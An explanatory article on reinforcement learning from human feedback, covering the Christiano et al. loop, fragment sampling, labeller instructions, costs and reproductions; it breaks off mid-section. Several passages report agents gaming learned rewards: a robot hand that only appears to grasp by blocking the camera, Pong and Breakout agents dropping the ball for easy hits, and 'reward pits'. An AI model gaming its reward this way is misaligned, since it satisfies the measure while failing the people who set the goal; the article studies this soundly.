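# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a loop: rollouts, fragment comparisons and reward-model updates

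## Why rewards are learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict how good each moment of behaviour is, and the agent trains on those predictions. The agent's behaviour then changes, the person compares some of the new behaviour, and the loop repeats. The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that applied it to video games and simulated robots. It later became a common step in training chatbots.

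### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the current screen of a game or the joint angles of a robot, and sends back an action. The policy is the network that chooses the action. Running the policy in the environment produces a rollout, and the record of its observations and actions is a trajectory.

In the classical setting the environment also sends back a number at every step, the reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

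$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about the goal, so if the reward omits something the designer cares about, training does not optimize for it.

### Rewards that are hard to write

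A video game's score is a convenient reward, but most tasks don't come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying the person who wrote it.

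The backflip is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the reward that the researchers wrote by hand to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flip over backwards:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{drive} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, height is the height of the body, drive measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are already moving, and backslide is backward speed. The formula has no term for the landing. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip, but the researchers thought the flip much less elegant than the one they got from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. This is a single behaviour, and the people judging the elegance had also invented the method and supplied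 the comparisons. Still, the formula shows why it is hard to write a reward by hand, since almost nobody could guess those coefficients, even though anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip.

The backflip is not unusual in needing some fiddling. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes reward design in practice as informal trial and error, in which people adjust the function until the agent behaves acceptably. The paper adds that mistakes occur even in tabular problems, which are small enough to list every state.

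### Why not show the agent what to do

If a person can demonstrate the task, nobody has to write a reward function by hand. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, then trains an agent on that reward. Both methods need someone who can perform the task, and a robot with many joints and a very non-human body may be too hard for anyone to control.

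Demonstrating a task is even harder in swarm robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag point out that an expert can hardly take the place of one robot in a swarm, and usually doesn't know what that robot should be doing, since the goal belongs to the swarm as a whole. The expert can still tell a better performance from a worse one. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues ordered the ways of instructing an agent from most to least expertise required: attaching a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's own attempt, and ranking two attempts.

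Comparisons also have a formal advantage. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the behaviour, with unknown weights. Each piece of feedback rules out some weightings. A perfect demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting state, but not how the inferior ones rank among themselves. Comparisons can order any two trajectories, wherever they begin. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states as a proposition that comparisons therefore leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. This concerns what each kind of feedback can settle in total, not how much each label contributes. A single comparison orders only one pair, while a single perfect demonstration ranks one trajectory against all its alternatives.

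Demonstrations and comparisons can also train the same reward model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) turns each demonstration into a comparison in which the demonstration is preferred to random behaviour.

### Why a person cannot score every step

In principle, a person could supply rewards in place of the environment, typing one in after each action. Some earlier systems worked roughly like this, with the agent learning only while a trainer was giving feedback. This is workable if the agent learns quickly, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The Atari agents of 2017 each trained for 50 million steps on one game, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second.

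A reward model lets the agent train for much longer than a person spends giving feedback. The person judges a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and the model learns to predict those judgements. It can then supply a reward for every step with little computation. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Training the backflip took under an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. However, the agent now maximises an estimate of the person's judgement, so any error in the estimate becomes part of its goal.

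All of this assumes that the person can recognise good behaviour on sight. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A labeller who misreads the picture will give the reward model wrong training data, whatever form the labels take.

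### Comparisons or scores

Although the reward model has to output numbers, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare fragments rather than score them, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They base this on their experience with labellers and report no measurement of it.

The researchers also tested a variant of the algorithm in which a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total instead of learning from comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies a great deal within a task. This makes the totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards so that in effect only the sign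 mattered, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because the totals came from a program, they contained no human inconsistency. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as training data for a network but doesn't test the claim about people.

However, Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people who rated one behaviour at a time reported less mental effort and did better at the task than people who chose between two. Kharyal and colleagues also object that a choice between two clips carries only one bit of information and is purely relative, so a labeller who sees two terrible clips can mark them as equal but has no way to mark them as terrible.

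Their own method, R4, uses coarse ratings such as bad, neutral and good. It takes one trajectory from each class and trains the reward model to put the predicted returns in the matching order. On simulated-robot benchmarks it matched or beat the comparison-based methods they tested. But R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so it never has to predict a score on a fixed scale, which is what went badly in 2017. The result is therefore stronger evidence against restricting people to two-way choices than against learning from rankings, and it doesn't strengthen the case for asking people for raw numerical scores.

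### Before 2017

The loop is older than its deep-learning version. In a 2011 method by Akrour and colleagues, a robot carries out a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a learning algorithm estimates the return from the rankings, and a search over policies uses that estimate to find the next candidate. The method describes a trajectory by sorting the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the fraction of time spent in each. The estimated return is a weighted sum of those fractions. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search used only the expert's rankings.

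Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a rule for choosing which policy to show the expert next, so that fewer answers were needed. On two small problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration.

In the 2011 and 2012 papers, the clustering produced the features automatically, although Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded. The real restrictions were that the estimated return had to be linear in those features and that the tasks were small.

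The expert in these experiments also ranked whole trajectories, which were 2,000 steps long in the maze. This is slow and makes the expert's preferences less clear. Akrour and colleagues wrote in their 2011 conclusion that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of the trajectory, and in 2014 they noted that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already compared short clips in their 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The clips ran from 10 to 300 steps, the longest covering a few seconds of riding a bicycle. Both clips in a pair had to begin in the same state, so the learner needed a simulator that it could start from any state. The researchers assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever clip came closer to it. The policies were simple functions of hand-chosen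 features, and a program judged the clips in place of a person.

Christiano and colleagues took the overall loop from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's. They replaced the linear models with deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. This let them move from problems with about four degrees of freedom to robots with dozens, and to Atari games played from the screen image. They also dropped the shared starting state, so the two clips in a pair generally begin in different situations. Most of their labellers were contractors who had a sentence or two of task description and no knowledge of the algorithm.

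The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. The researchers estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments had, using less than ten times as much human time.

### The testbeds and the synthetic labeller

Four families of tasks recur in the experiments on this loop.

- Atari games: the agent sees the screen of a 1970s or 1980s console game, and the true reward is the game's score.
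- MuJoCo robots: a physics simulator moves simple bodies such as Hopper or the four-legged Ant, and the true reward depends on quantities such as position and speed.
- DeepMind Control: a suite of movement tasks for simulated bodies, which also runs on MuJoCo.
- Meta-world: a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

Each of these tasks has a true reward, which experimenters hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to measure how well the agent did. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell over, because the agent would have learned from an early ending that falling is bad. They also removed the penalties for large torques from the robots' true reward, because labellers can't see torque in a video.

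When a task has a hidden true reward, a program called a synthetic labeller can answer the comparisons in place of a person. It adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total, or declares a tie if the totals are equal. Akrour and colleagues used one in 2012, giving reproducibility as their reason, and averaged their results over 101 runs. Synthetic labellers also save human time. Christiano and colleagues removed the parts of their algorithm one at a time and retrained to find out what each contributed, with five runs per robot task and 700 labels per run. At three to five seconds an answer, a person would have needed three to five hours to label a single variant on a single task. Their results with human labellers come from one run per task.

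People's comparisons match the true reward less reliably than the program's. In the user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts got 12.8% of their pairwise comparisons wrong. Some disagreements with the true reward aren't mistakes, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers in which, for some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return, even though the interface displayed the returns.

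Random errors are fairly easy to simulate. The simulated user in *Programming by Feedback* may answer wrongly when two demonstrations are close in quality, and the experimenters can set how close they must be. This noise does not reproduce a shared human preference for the lower-scoring clip, because the simulated user's answers are still based on the benchmark's reward.

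## One pass through the loop, and what it achieved

The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues trains the policy and the reward model side by side. The reward model, written $\hat{r}$, maps an observation and an action to a number. Three processes keep the two networks up to date:

1. The policy runs in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$.
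2. A program picks pairs of fragments from these trajectories and shows them to a person, who says which is better.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons that the person has made so far.

Trajectories go from the policy to the labeller, comparisons go from the labeller to the reward model, and the reward model's new weights go back to the process that trains the policy.

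### Running the three processes at once

In the 2017 experiments the processes ran asynchronously, so the policy kept playing while a person watched clips, and the reward model kept training between answers. On Atari, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of play. In a run of 50 million steps with about 5,500 labels, it processed each label about 900 times on average.

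Matthew Rahtz reproduced the algorithm as a side project and published his code, in which each process is a separate program and queues carry data between them. The program that plays the game can easily produce more clips, so it adds one only when the queue is empty and throws away the rest, and it never has to pause. Each answer takes a person's time, so the labelling program waits for room in the queue instead of discarding any. The program that trains the policy has its own copy of the reward model, which receives every update automatically.

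The drawback is that the number of labels per training step depends on how fast people work. If the labeller takes a break, the policy keeps training against a reward model that gets no new labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed the irregular progress of their Hopper robot to one contractor who did not follow the usual labelling schedule. AE Studio, a software consultancy that wrote its own version of the algorithm, describes the same problem in *DIY RLHF*. A single user can't label continuously, and the reward model or the agent could overfit while the user is away. AE Studio therefore made each stage wait for the one before it.

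### The loop as a sequence of steps

The open-source Python library imitation also runs the stages in order. The user chooses the total number of comparisons $N$, the fragment length $L$, the number of agent training steps $T$, and a setting called `num_iterations`, here $K$. The code reserves a share of the comparisons, 10% by default, for an initial pass, and divides the rest among $K$ further passes according to the label schedule. A pass with $n$ comparisons goes as follows:

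1. Sample trajectories that contain at least $2nL$ steps in total.
2. Cut $2n$ fragments of $L$ steps from them at random, and pair the fragments up.
3. Gather a preference for each of the $n$ pairs.
4. Add the pairs and the preferences to the dataset.
5. Train the reward model on the dataset, for longer on the initial pass.
6. Train the agent on the reward model's predictions for $T/K$ steps.
7. Return to step 1 for the next pass.

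The reward model therefore stays fixed while the agent trains, whereas in the asynchronous version both change together.

In step 1, the code starts with trajectories from the agent's last round of training. It takes the most recent first, because they come from the version of the policy closest to the current one. If there aren't enough, it runs the current policy to generate the rest. Unused trajectories don't carry over to later passes, so new comparisons show only recent behaviour, although old comparisons stay in the dataset.

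The loop makes $K+1$ passes, the initial one and $K$ others. The agent trains for $T/K$ steps on each pass, so it trains for longer than the user asked, by 20% with five iterations and by less than 2% with sixty. There is no change to the loop in the notes for version 1.0.1, the latest release in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*.

The imitation tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons* shows the log of a small run on a pendulum task with 200 comparisons and `num_iterations` set to 5. The code requested 20, 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25 comparisons over six passes. The 51 comparisons in the second pass required 102 fragments of 100 steps, or 10,200 steps. The code took 5% of these, 510 steps, from rollouts that mix in random actions. Only 1,600 of the remaining 9,690 steps were available from training, so the current policy had to produce 8,090 more. The preference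 for recent trajectories made no difference here because the code used every step available from training.

By the last pass, the reward model ordered about 96% of its training comparisons correctly, but the agent's true score was around −1,200 per episode, the same as at the start. The agent had trained for only about 12,000 steps, and a comment in the code recommends sixty iterations for better performance, so the run shows how the loop works but isn't a fair test of the method. The preferences also came from a program. *Preference Comparisons*, the library's documentation page, lists a synthetic labeller as the only built-in option, so anyone who wants human labels has to write the code to collect them.

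### Results on eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each benchmark task in three ways: on comparisons from a person, on comparisons from a synthetic labeller, and by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They wanted the agents trained on comparisons to do nearly as well as those that received the true reward at every step.

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making the Ant robot walk. The human-labelled runs used 700 comparisons, and the synthetic ones used 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 labels, the agents' average performance nearly matched that of reinforcement learning with the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable and its results varied more.

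With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those that trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the synthetic labels contain no information beyond the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that typically leads to high reward. The agent is then rewarded for a promising move before the true reward arrives. Rahtz noticed a possible case of this when reproducing the work in Pong, where the game awards a point only when the ball gets past a player. After training on synthetic labels, the reward model also seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball.

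Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they did significantly better. The contractors' instructions for Ant prioritized standing upright over moving to the right, which helped the robot learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The Ant result is therefore partly due to the instructions, which gave the contractors a slightly different goal from the true reward used to generate the synthetic labels.

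Contractors labelled six of the tasks. Because time was short, one of the paper's authors labelled the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, so those two results are weak evidence of how well a newcomer would do.

### Results on seven Atari games

Atari was harder. The human-labelled agents had 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed even when a program supplied the labels:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to reinforcement learning on the true score.
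- On Seaquest and Q*bert, synthetic labels eventually led to nearly the same performance, but learning was slower.
- On Breakout and Space Invaders, synthetic labels never caught up. The agents still improved a lot, often clearing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring about 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling may explain the difference. The uneven pace matters because the loop is asynchronous. If a contractor answers many questions in a short burst, the labels all describe the few situations that the policy was reaching at the time.

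With human labels, the agent did worst at Q*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. It never learned to beat the first level, although with synthetic labels it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing and hard to judge. This would affect a person more than the program that produces synthetic labels, which only has to add up the points.

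In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that moves at random rarely manages it, so it learns little from the score. Synthetic labels have the same weakness, because the program marks two clips as tied when they earn the same score. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent made progress towards passing a car, which gave it something to learn from before it could overtake. The agent trained on human labels achieved results comparable to those of DQN, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm.

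Each human-labelled curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs per robot task and three per Atari game. With identical settings, reinforcement learning can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. So the Q*bert failure could partly be bad luck, and the size of the Enduro advantage is uncertain. The general finding that agents can learn these tasks from comparisons is more certain, because it holds across most of the fifteen tasks and the synthetic runs support it.

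### Behaviours that have no score

Christiano and colleagues also taught three new behaviours that no benchmark scores, using the same settings and supplying the labels themselves:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Lands upright and repeats the flip consistently |
| Half-Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
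| The Enduro car stays level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of an episode, but changes in the background confuse it |

The Enduro result shows most clearly that the labels determined the goal. In the same game, a different instruction to the labeller produced an agent that kept pace with other cars instead of overtaking them. None of these behaviours has a true reward to check it against, so the evidence is the researchers' own description and videos.

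Later work has made this kind of teaching faster. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the labeller compare groups of clips, and each judgement generates several pairwise preferences. With this method, Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, and Walker, a two-legged robot, learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes. These totals count the generated preferences, so the labeller made fewer judgements.

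### What a run cost

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues rented a virtual machine with 16 processors and one graphics card for about $700 a month, or roughly $25 for the day or so that training took. Collecting 5,000 labels took around five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling.

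Each Atari comparison showed two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The conference version of the abstract by Christiano and colleagues gives a lower overall figure of about 0.1%.

The $61 total covers one run once everything works. It leaves out the researchers' time, earlier failed runs, and the repeat runs needed to check whether a result is reliable.

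### What reproductions found hard

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) gives an idea of the other time and money required. Rahtz expected the project to take three months of spare time, but it took eight. Cloud computing cost about $850. Most of the work was debugging, and getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

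The bugs were hard to find because the reward model's accuracy on comparisons looked fine, even though training failed for a couple of months. The policy and the reward model both receive observations, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them (rescale them to a standard range) for the reward model. The program also normalised the predicted rewards incorrectly, which showed up only on a close look at the predicted rewards themselves.

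Another bug involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The reward model processes both clips in a pair with the same weights, but the program switched off different parts for each clip. When Rahtz corrected this, training stopped working, yet the accuracy again looked the same. Comparison accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward model is fit to train an agent.

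Near the end of the project, Rahtz reran the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, with settings that had worked before. Only one run in three succeeded. The failure rate doesn't apply to the 2017 implementation, which was different, but it shows how unreliable the result of a single run can be.

The reproduction eventually succeeded on three tasks: the dot and Pong with synthetic labels, and staying level with other cars in Enduro with human labels. The Enduro run took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons. Rahtz's code worked without several parts of the original algorithm, including the ensemble of reward models and the declining label rate. The basic loop is evidently enough for some tasks, although these were fairly easy, and Rahtz had modified Enduro so that the weather didn't change. Rahtz notes that by the end the Enduro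 comparisons covered nearly every position the car could take on the track. The reward model may have memorised them, so its success doesn't show that it could judge unfamiliar situations.

AE Studio had a similar experience when it moved from a simple task to Atari. In *DIY RLHF*, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart after two rounds of labelling and training that took less than 30 minutes in total. After the first round it kept the pole up but drifted to the left, and the second round almost eliminated the drift. On Pong, the agent learned to return balls in the bottom half of the screen but lost every point in the top half. On Donkey Kong, it headed for the first ladder and got stuck halfway there. The team believed more training would probably have fixed both problems but didn't try it, so it isn't clear whether the policy needed more practice or the reward model had learned the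 wrong thing.

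## Cutting rollouts into fragments and asking for comparisons

Labellers don't watch whole rollouts. A program first cuts short fragments out of the trajectories and arranges them in pairs. In imitation, a class called RandomFragmenter does this job. It takes a set of trajectories, a fragment length $L$ and a number of pairs $n$, and works as follows:

1. Discard every trajectory shorter than $L$ steps. If none is left, stop with an error.
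2. Pick one of the remaining trajectories at random, with probability proportional to its length.
3. Pick a starting step uniformly from those that leave room for $L$ steps.
4. Copy out the $L$ steps that begin there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $2n$ fragments. Pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

The weighting in step 2 makes steps from long and short trajectories equally likely, on average, to appear in a fragment. If the trajectories contain $S$ steps in total, the code picks a trajectory of $m$ steps with probability $m/S$, and the fragment covers $L/m$ of it. The average chance that a step appears in a given fragment is therefore $(m/S)(L/m) = L/S$, which doesn't depend on $m$.

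Each draw is independent, so two fragments can overlap, even within one pair. The class logs a warning if the trajectories contain fewer than ten times as many steps as the fragments need, because many steps will then appear more than once. The library's training loop guarantees only $2nL$ steps, just enough to fill the fragments once. At that minimum, more than a third of the steps end up in no fragment, while others appear several times.

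### Steps that labellers rarely see

The documentation of RandomFragmenter lists two biases, one of which is that trajectories shorter than $L$ never reach the labeller. If an episode ends as soon as the agent fails, the labeller never judges the quickest failures.

The other bias affects steps near the start and end of a trajectory, because fewer fragments can contain them. Take a trajectory of ten steps and fragments of four. A fragment can start at any of the first seven steps, and each start is equally likely:

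| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible fragments that contain it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The labeller is four times as likely to see step 5 as step 1 or step 10. The bias gets worse as fragments get longer relative to the episode. The library's pendulum tutorial uses 100-step fragments. A 200-step episode has 101 possible fragments of that length, and the two middle steps each appear in 100 of them, while the last step appears in only one.

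This bias matters most when the important event happens at the end of an episode, for example when the robot falls or finishes its task and the episode stops. It hardly matters when episodes are very long. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) removed the boundaries between episodes, so each round of training produced effectively one trajectory of 100,000 steps. The fragments were 25 steps long, so the bias affected only 24 steps at each end.

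Ibarz and colleagues drew their pairs uniformly at random. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept the ones on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In both cases, the two fragments in a pair had the same length. The reward model scores a fragment by adding up the rewards it predicts for each step, so a longer fragment could score higher or lower merely because it has more steps.

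### How long a fragment should be

In the 2017 Atari experiments, a fragment was 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. On the simulated robots it was 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by watching how long people took to answer. When clips were very short, labellers spent most of their time understanding the situation. With longer clips, the time to judge a pair grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers looked for the shortest length in that proportional range. On Atari, people also found longer clips easier to compare, because a single frame gives little context.

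Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less so per frame. The loss per frame makes sense because the labeller gives one answer however many frames the clip contains. If a 25-step clip wins, the reward model is trained to give it a higher total reward, but the answer doesn't identify which of the 25 steps made the clip better.

The 2017 paper tested cutting the robot fragments down to a single step. Performance differed greatly, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They didn't run the test on Atari, where the reward model takes four consecutive frames. The test held the number of labels fixed at 700, which covers 1,400 steps of behaviour with single-step fragments and 21,000 to 84,000 with full-length ones. The labels came from a program, which can score one step as easily as sixty,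 so the result reflects how much the reward model learns from each label. Human labellers would have the added difficulty of judging very short clips.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents for several labellers with conflicting goals, fitting a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons. On a version of the Cheetah robot, one scripted labeller preferred speed and the other preferred saving energy. With 300 comparisons per labeller, the researchers tried fragments of 50 steps, 35 steps and one step. Agents trained on the shorter fragments improved faster at first but stopped improving by about 200,000 steps. Agents trained on 50-step fragments overtook them and kept improving.

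Adikari and colleagues then kept the length at 50 and replaced uniform sampling of pairs with a sampler that favoured uncertain ones. It scored ten candidate pairs for every one it kept, picking those about which the reward model was least certain. This helped consistently, but much less than longer fragments did. Someone with a limited labelling budget should therefore probably get the fragment length right before building such a sampler.

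The evidence for this is limited. The comparison comes from one robot, and the lengths ranged over a factor of fifty, which made it easier for length to look important. The budget counted labels, not the extra time a person would have needed to judge longer clips. All the fragments came from exploratory behaviour collected before training on the comparisons began. In a loop that shows the current policy's behaviour, many pairs may look alike, so careful selection could help more.

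### What the labeller is told

In 2017, the contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet and opened a web page that showed one pair of clips after another. For both robots and games, the basic instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen". A short guide explained what counted as better in each task.

For Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and if the two clips were about equal on that, the clip with the higher centre was better. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, staying at an intermediate distance throughout the clip was better than being near the target for part of it and far away for the rest. A penalty on squared distance would have the same effect, because distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 2. The Reacher rule is therefore a form of reward design written in plain English.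 Somebody still had to decide how the robot should trade off these cases, although writing a sentence is much easier than tuning a formula.

Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They then had to judge only what happened in the clip, giving the agent no credit for having more lives or being on a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. They were to treat a clip as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying or might contain a frame of it dying.

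These rules are needed because the agent adds up predicted rewards over its whole trajectory. If labellers gave credit for a good position as well as for the events that led to it, the agent would collect that credit again at every later step. The rules are hard to follow because the two clips usually start in different situations, and people naturally prefer the agent that seems to be doing better overall.

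At three to five seconds per comparison, annotators have little time for such distinctions. Ibarz and colleagues later budgeted for a similar rate of 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, and described comparisons as an inefficient channel that carries only a few hundred bits per hour.

### Four answers

The contractors answered with the arrow keys:

| Answer | Key | What the dataset records |
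|---|---|---|
| Left clip is better | Left | Full weight on the left clip |
| Right clip is better | Right | Full weight on the right clip |
| Tie | Up | Half the weight on each clip |
| Can't tell | Down | Nothing, and the pair is dropped |

A tie still trains the reward model by pushing the predicted totals of the two clips towards each other. A "can't tell" answer wastes the labeller's time, so the Atari instructions limited it to cases of real confusion. Such cases were common in the pendulum task because the pendulum was often off screen. The guide for that task added a rule that a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen beats one that is off screen, which turned some of the unanswerable pairs into usable labels.

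Ties are common in games where points are rare, because two short clips often both score nothing. Christiano and colleagues found that ties never made up a large majority of their data and thought them informative as long as they weren't too common. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, two exploration games that Ibarz and colleagues added, a high proportion of pairs had no reward in either clip. A tie between two such clips shows that they are equally good, but not what a good clip looks like.

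By default, the synthetic labeller in the imitation library chooses the better clip with a probability that depends on the gap in total true reward. If the totals are equal, it picks a winner at random instead of recording a tie. It records a tie if the user sets its temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, or turns off the random draw so that it returns the probability itself, which is one half for equal totals. The library's accuracy figure then counts every tie as a win for the second clip, which a comment in the code calls misleading. This doesn't affect training, but it matters to anyone who uses the accuracy figure to check a reward model.

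To get more information from each answer, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed options with a number between 0 and 1, so that a labeller could express a weak preference as, say, 0.87. In five simulated-robot experiments, agents trained on these grades earned more reward than agents trained on the usual three options. However, a program computed the grades from the reward of the winning clip alone. Two excellent clips that were almost equally good would get a grade close to 1, as if one were far better. The grades therefore gave the reward model information about how good the winner was, which an ordinary comparison leaves out, and the experiments don't show whether people could reliably grade the difference between two clips.

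### How often people get it wrong

For their human-labelled runs, Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who had the same instruction to judge only what they could see in the clip. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were wrong, a slightly lower error rate than that of the experts in the 2025 study of groupwise comparison.

To measure the effect of these mistakes, the researchers trained agents on synthetic labels, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most of the nine games, with the exception of Montezuma's Revenge, where they seriously hurt performance. Rewards in that game are so rare that few comparisons carry any information about them, which is probably why a few wrong labels can do so much harm.

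Random mistakes therefore don't explain most of the gap between human and synthetic labels. Human labels did clearly worse in three games: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Delay may be part of the reason, because people labelled new clips only about every six hours, or roughly every twelve rounds of training, while the program labelled clips after every round. There was also only one human-labelled run per game to examine. But Ibarz and colleagues trace most of the trouble to the labellers' attempts to help.

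### Labellers who try to steer the agent

A labeller who sees that the agent is far from scoring may start to reward small steps in the right direction, which is called reward shaping. This can work very well, as it did in 2017 when labellers gave the Enduro agent credit for approaching other cars. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and shaping is probably the reason there too.

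In other games, the human feedback backfired. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent learned to drop the ball sometimes because play then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying. The agent became passive, because the safest way to avoid dying is to do very little.

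The labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably hoping it would keep going. But this created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. The reward model had learned to reward the agent for being in a promising place, so the agent could keep collecting reward without getting any further.

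Helpful and harmful shaping look much the same to labellers. In both cases, they prefer the clip that seems closer to success. This works only if the agent can't earn the reward repeatedly without finishing the task, which is hard to judge from two clips of under two seconds. Telling labellers to judge only the visible outcome isn't enough to prevent shaping, because these labellers had been told to do so. Demonstrations were a better way to guide exploration in these games.

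Shaping differs from random labeling error because the labels can be perfectly consistent and still describe a different goal from the one the experimenter had in mind, so collecting more of them won't help.

### Simulating imperfect labellers

Researchers have also tried to build human failings into the synthetic labeller. The best-known attempt is by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Their simulated labellers, which they call teachers, start from a formula for the probability that a labeller prefers fragment $i$ to fragment $j$:

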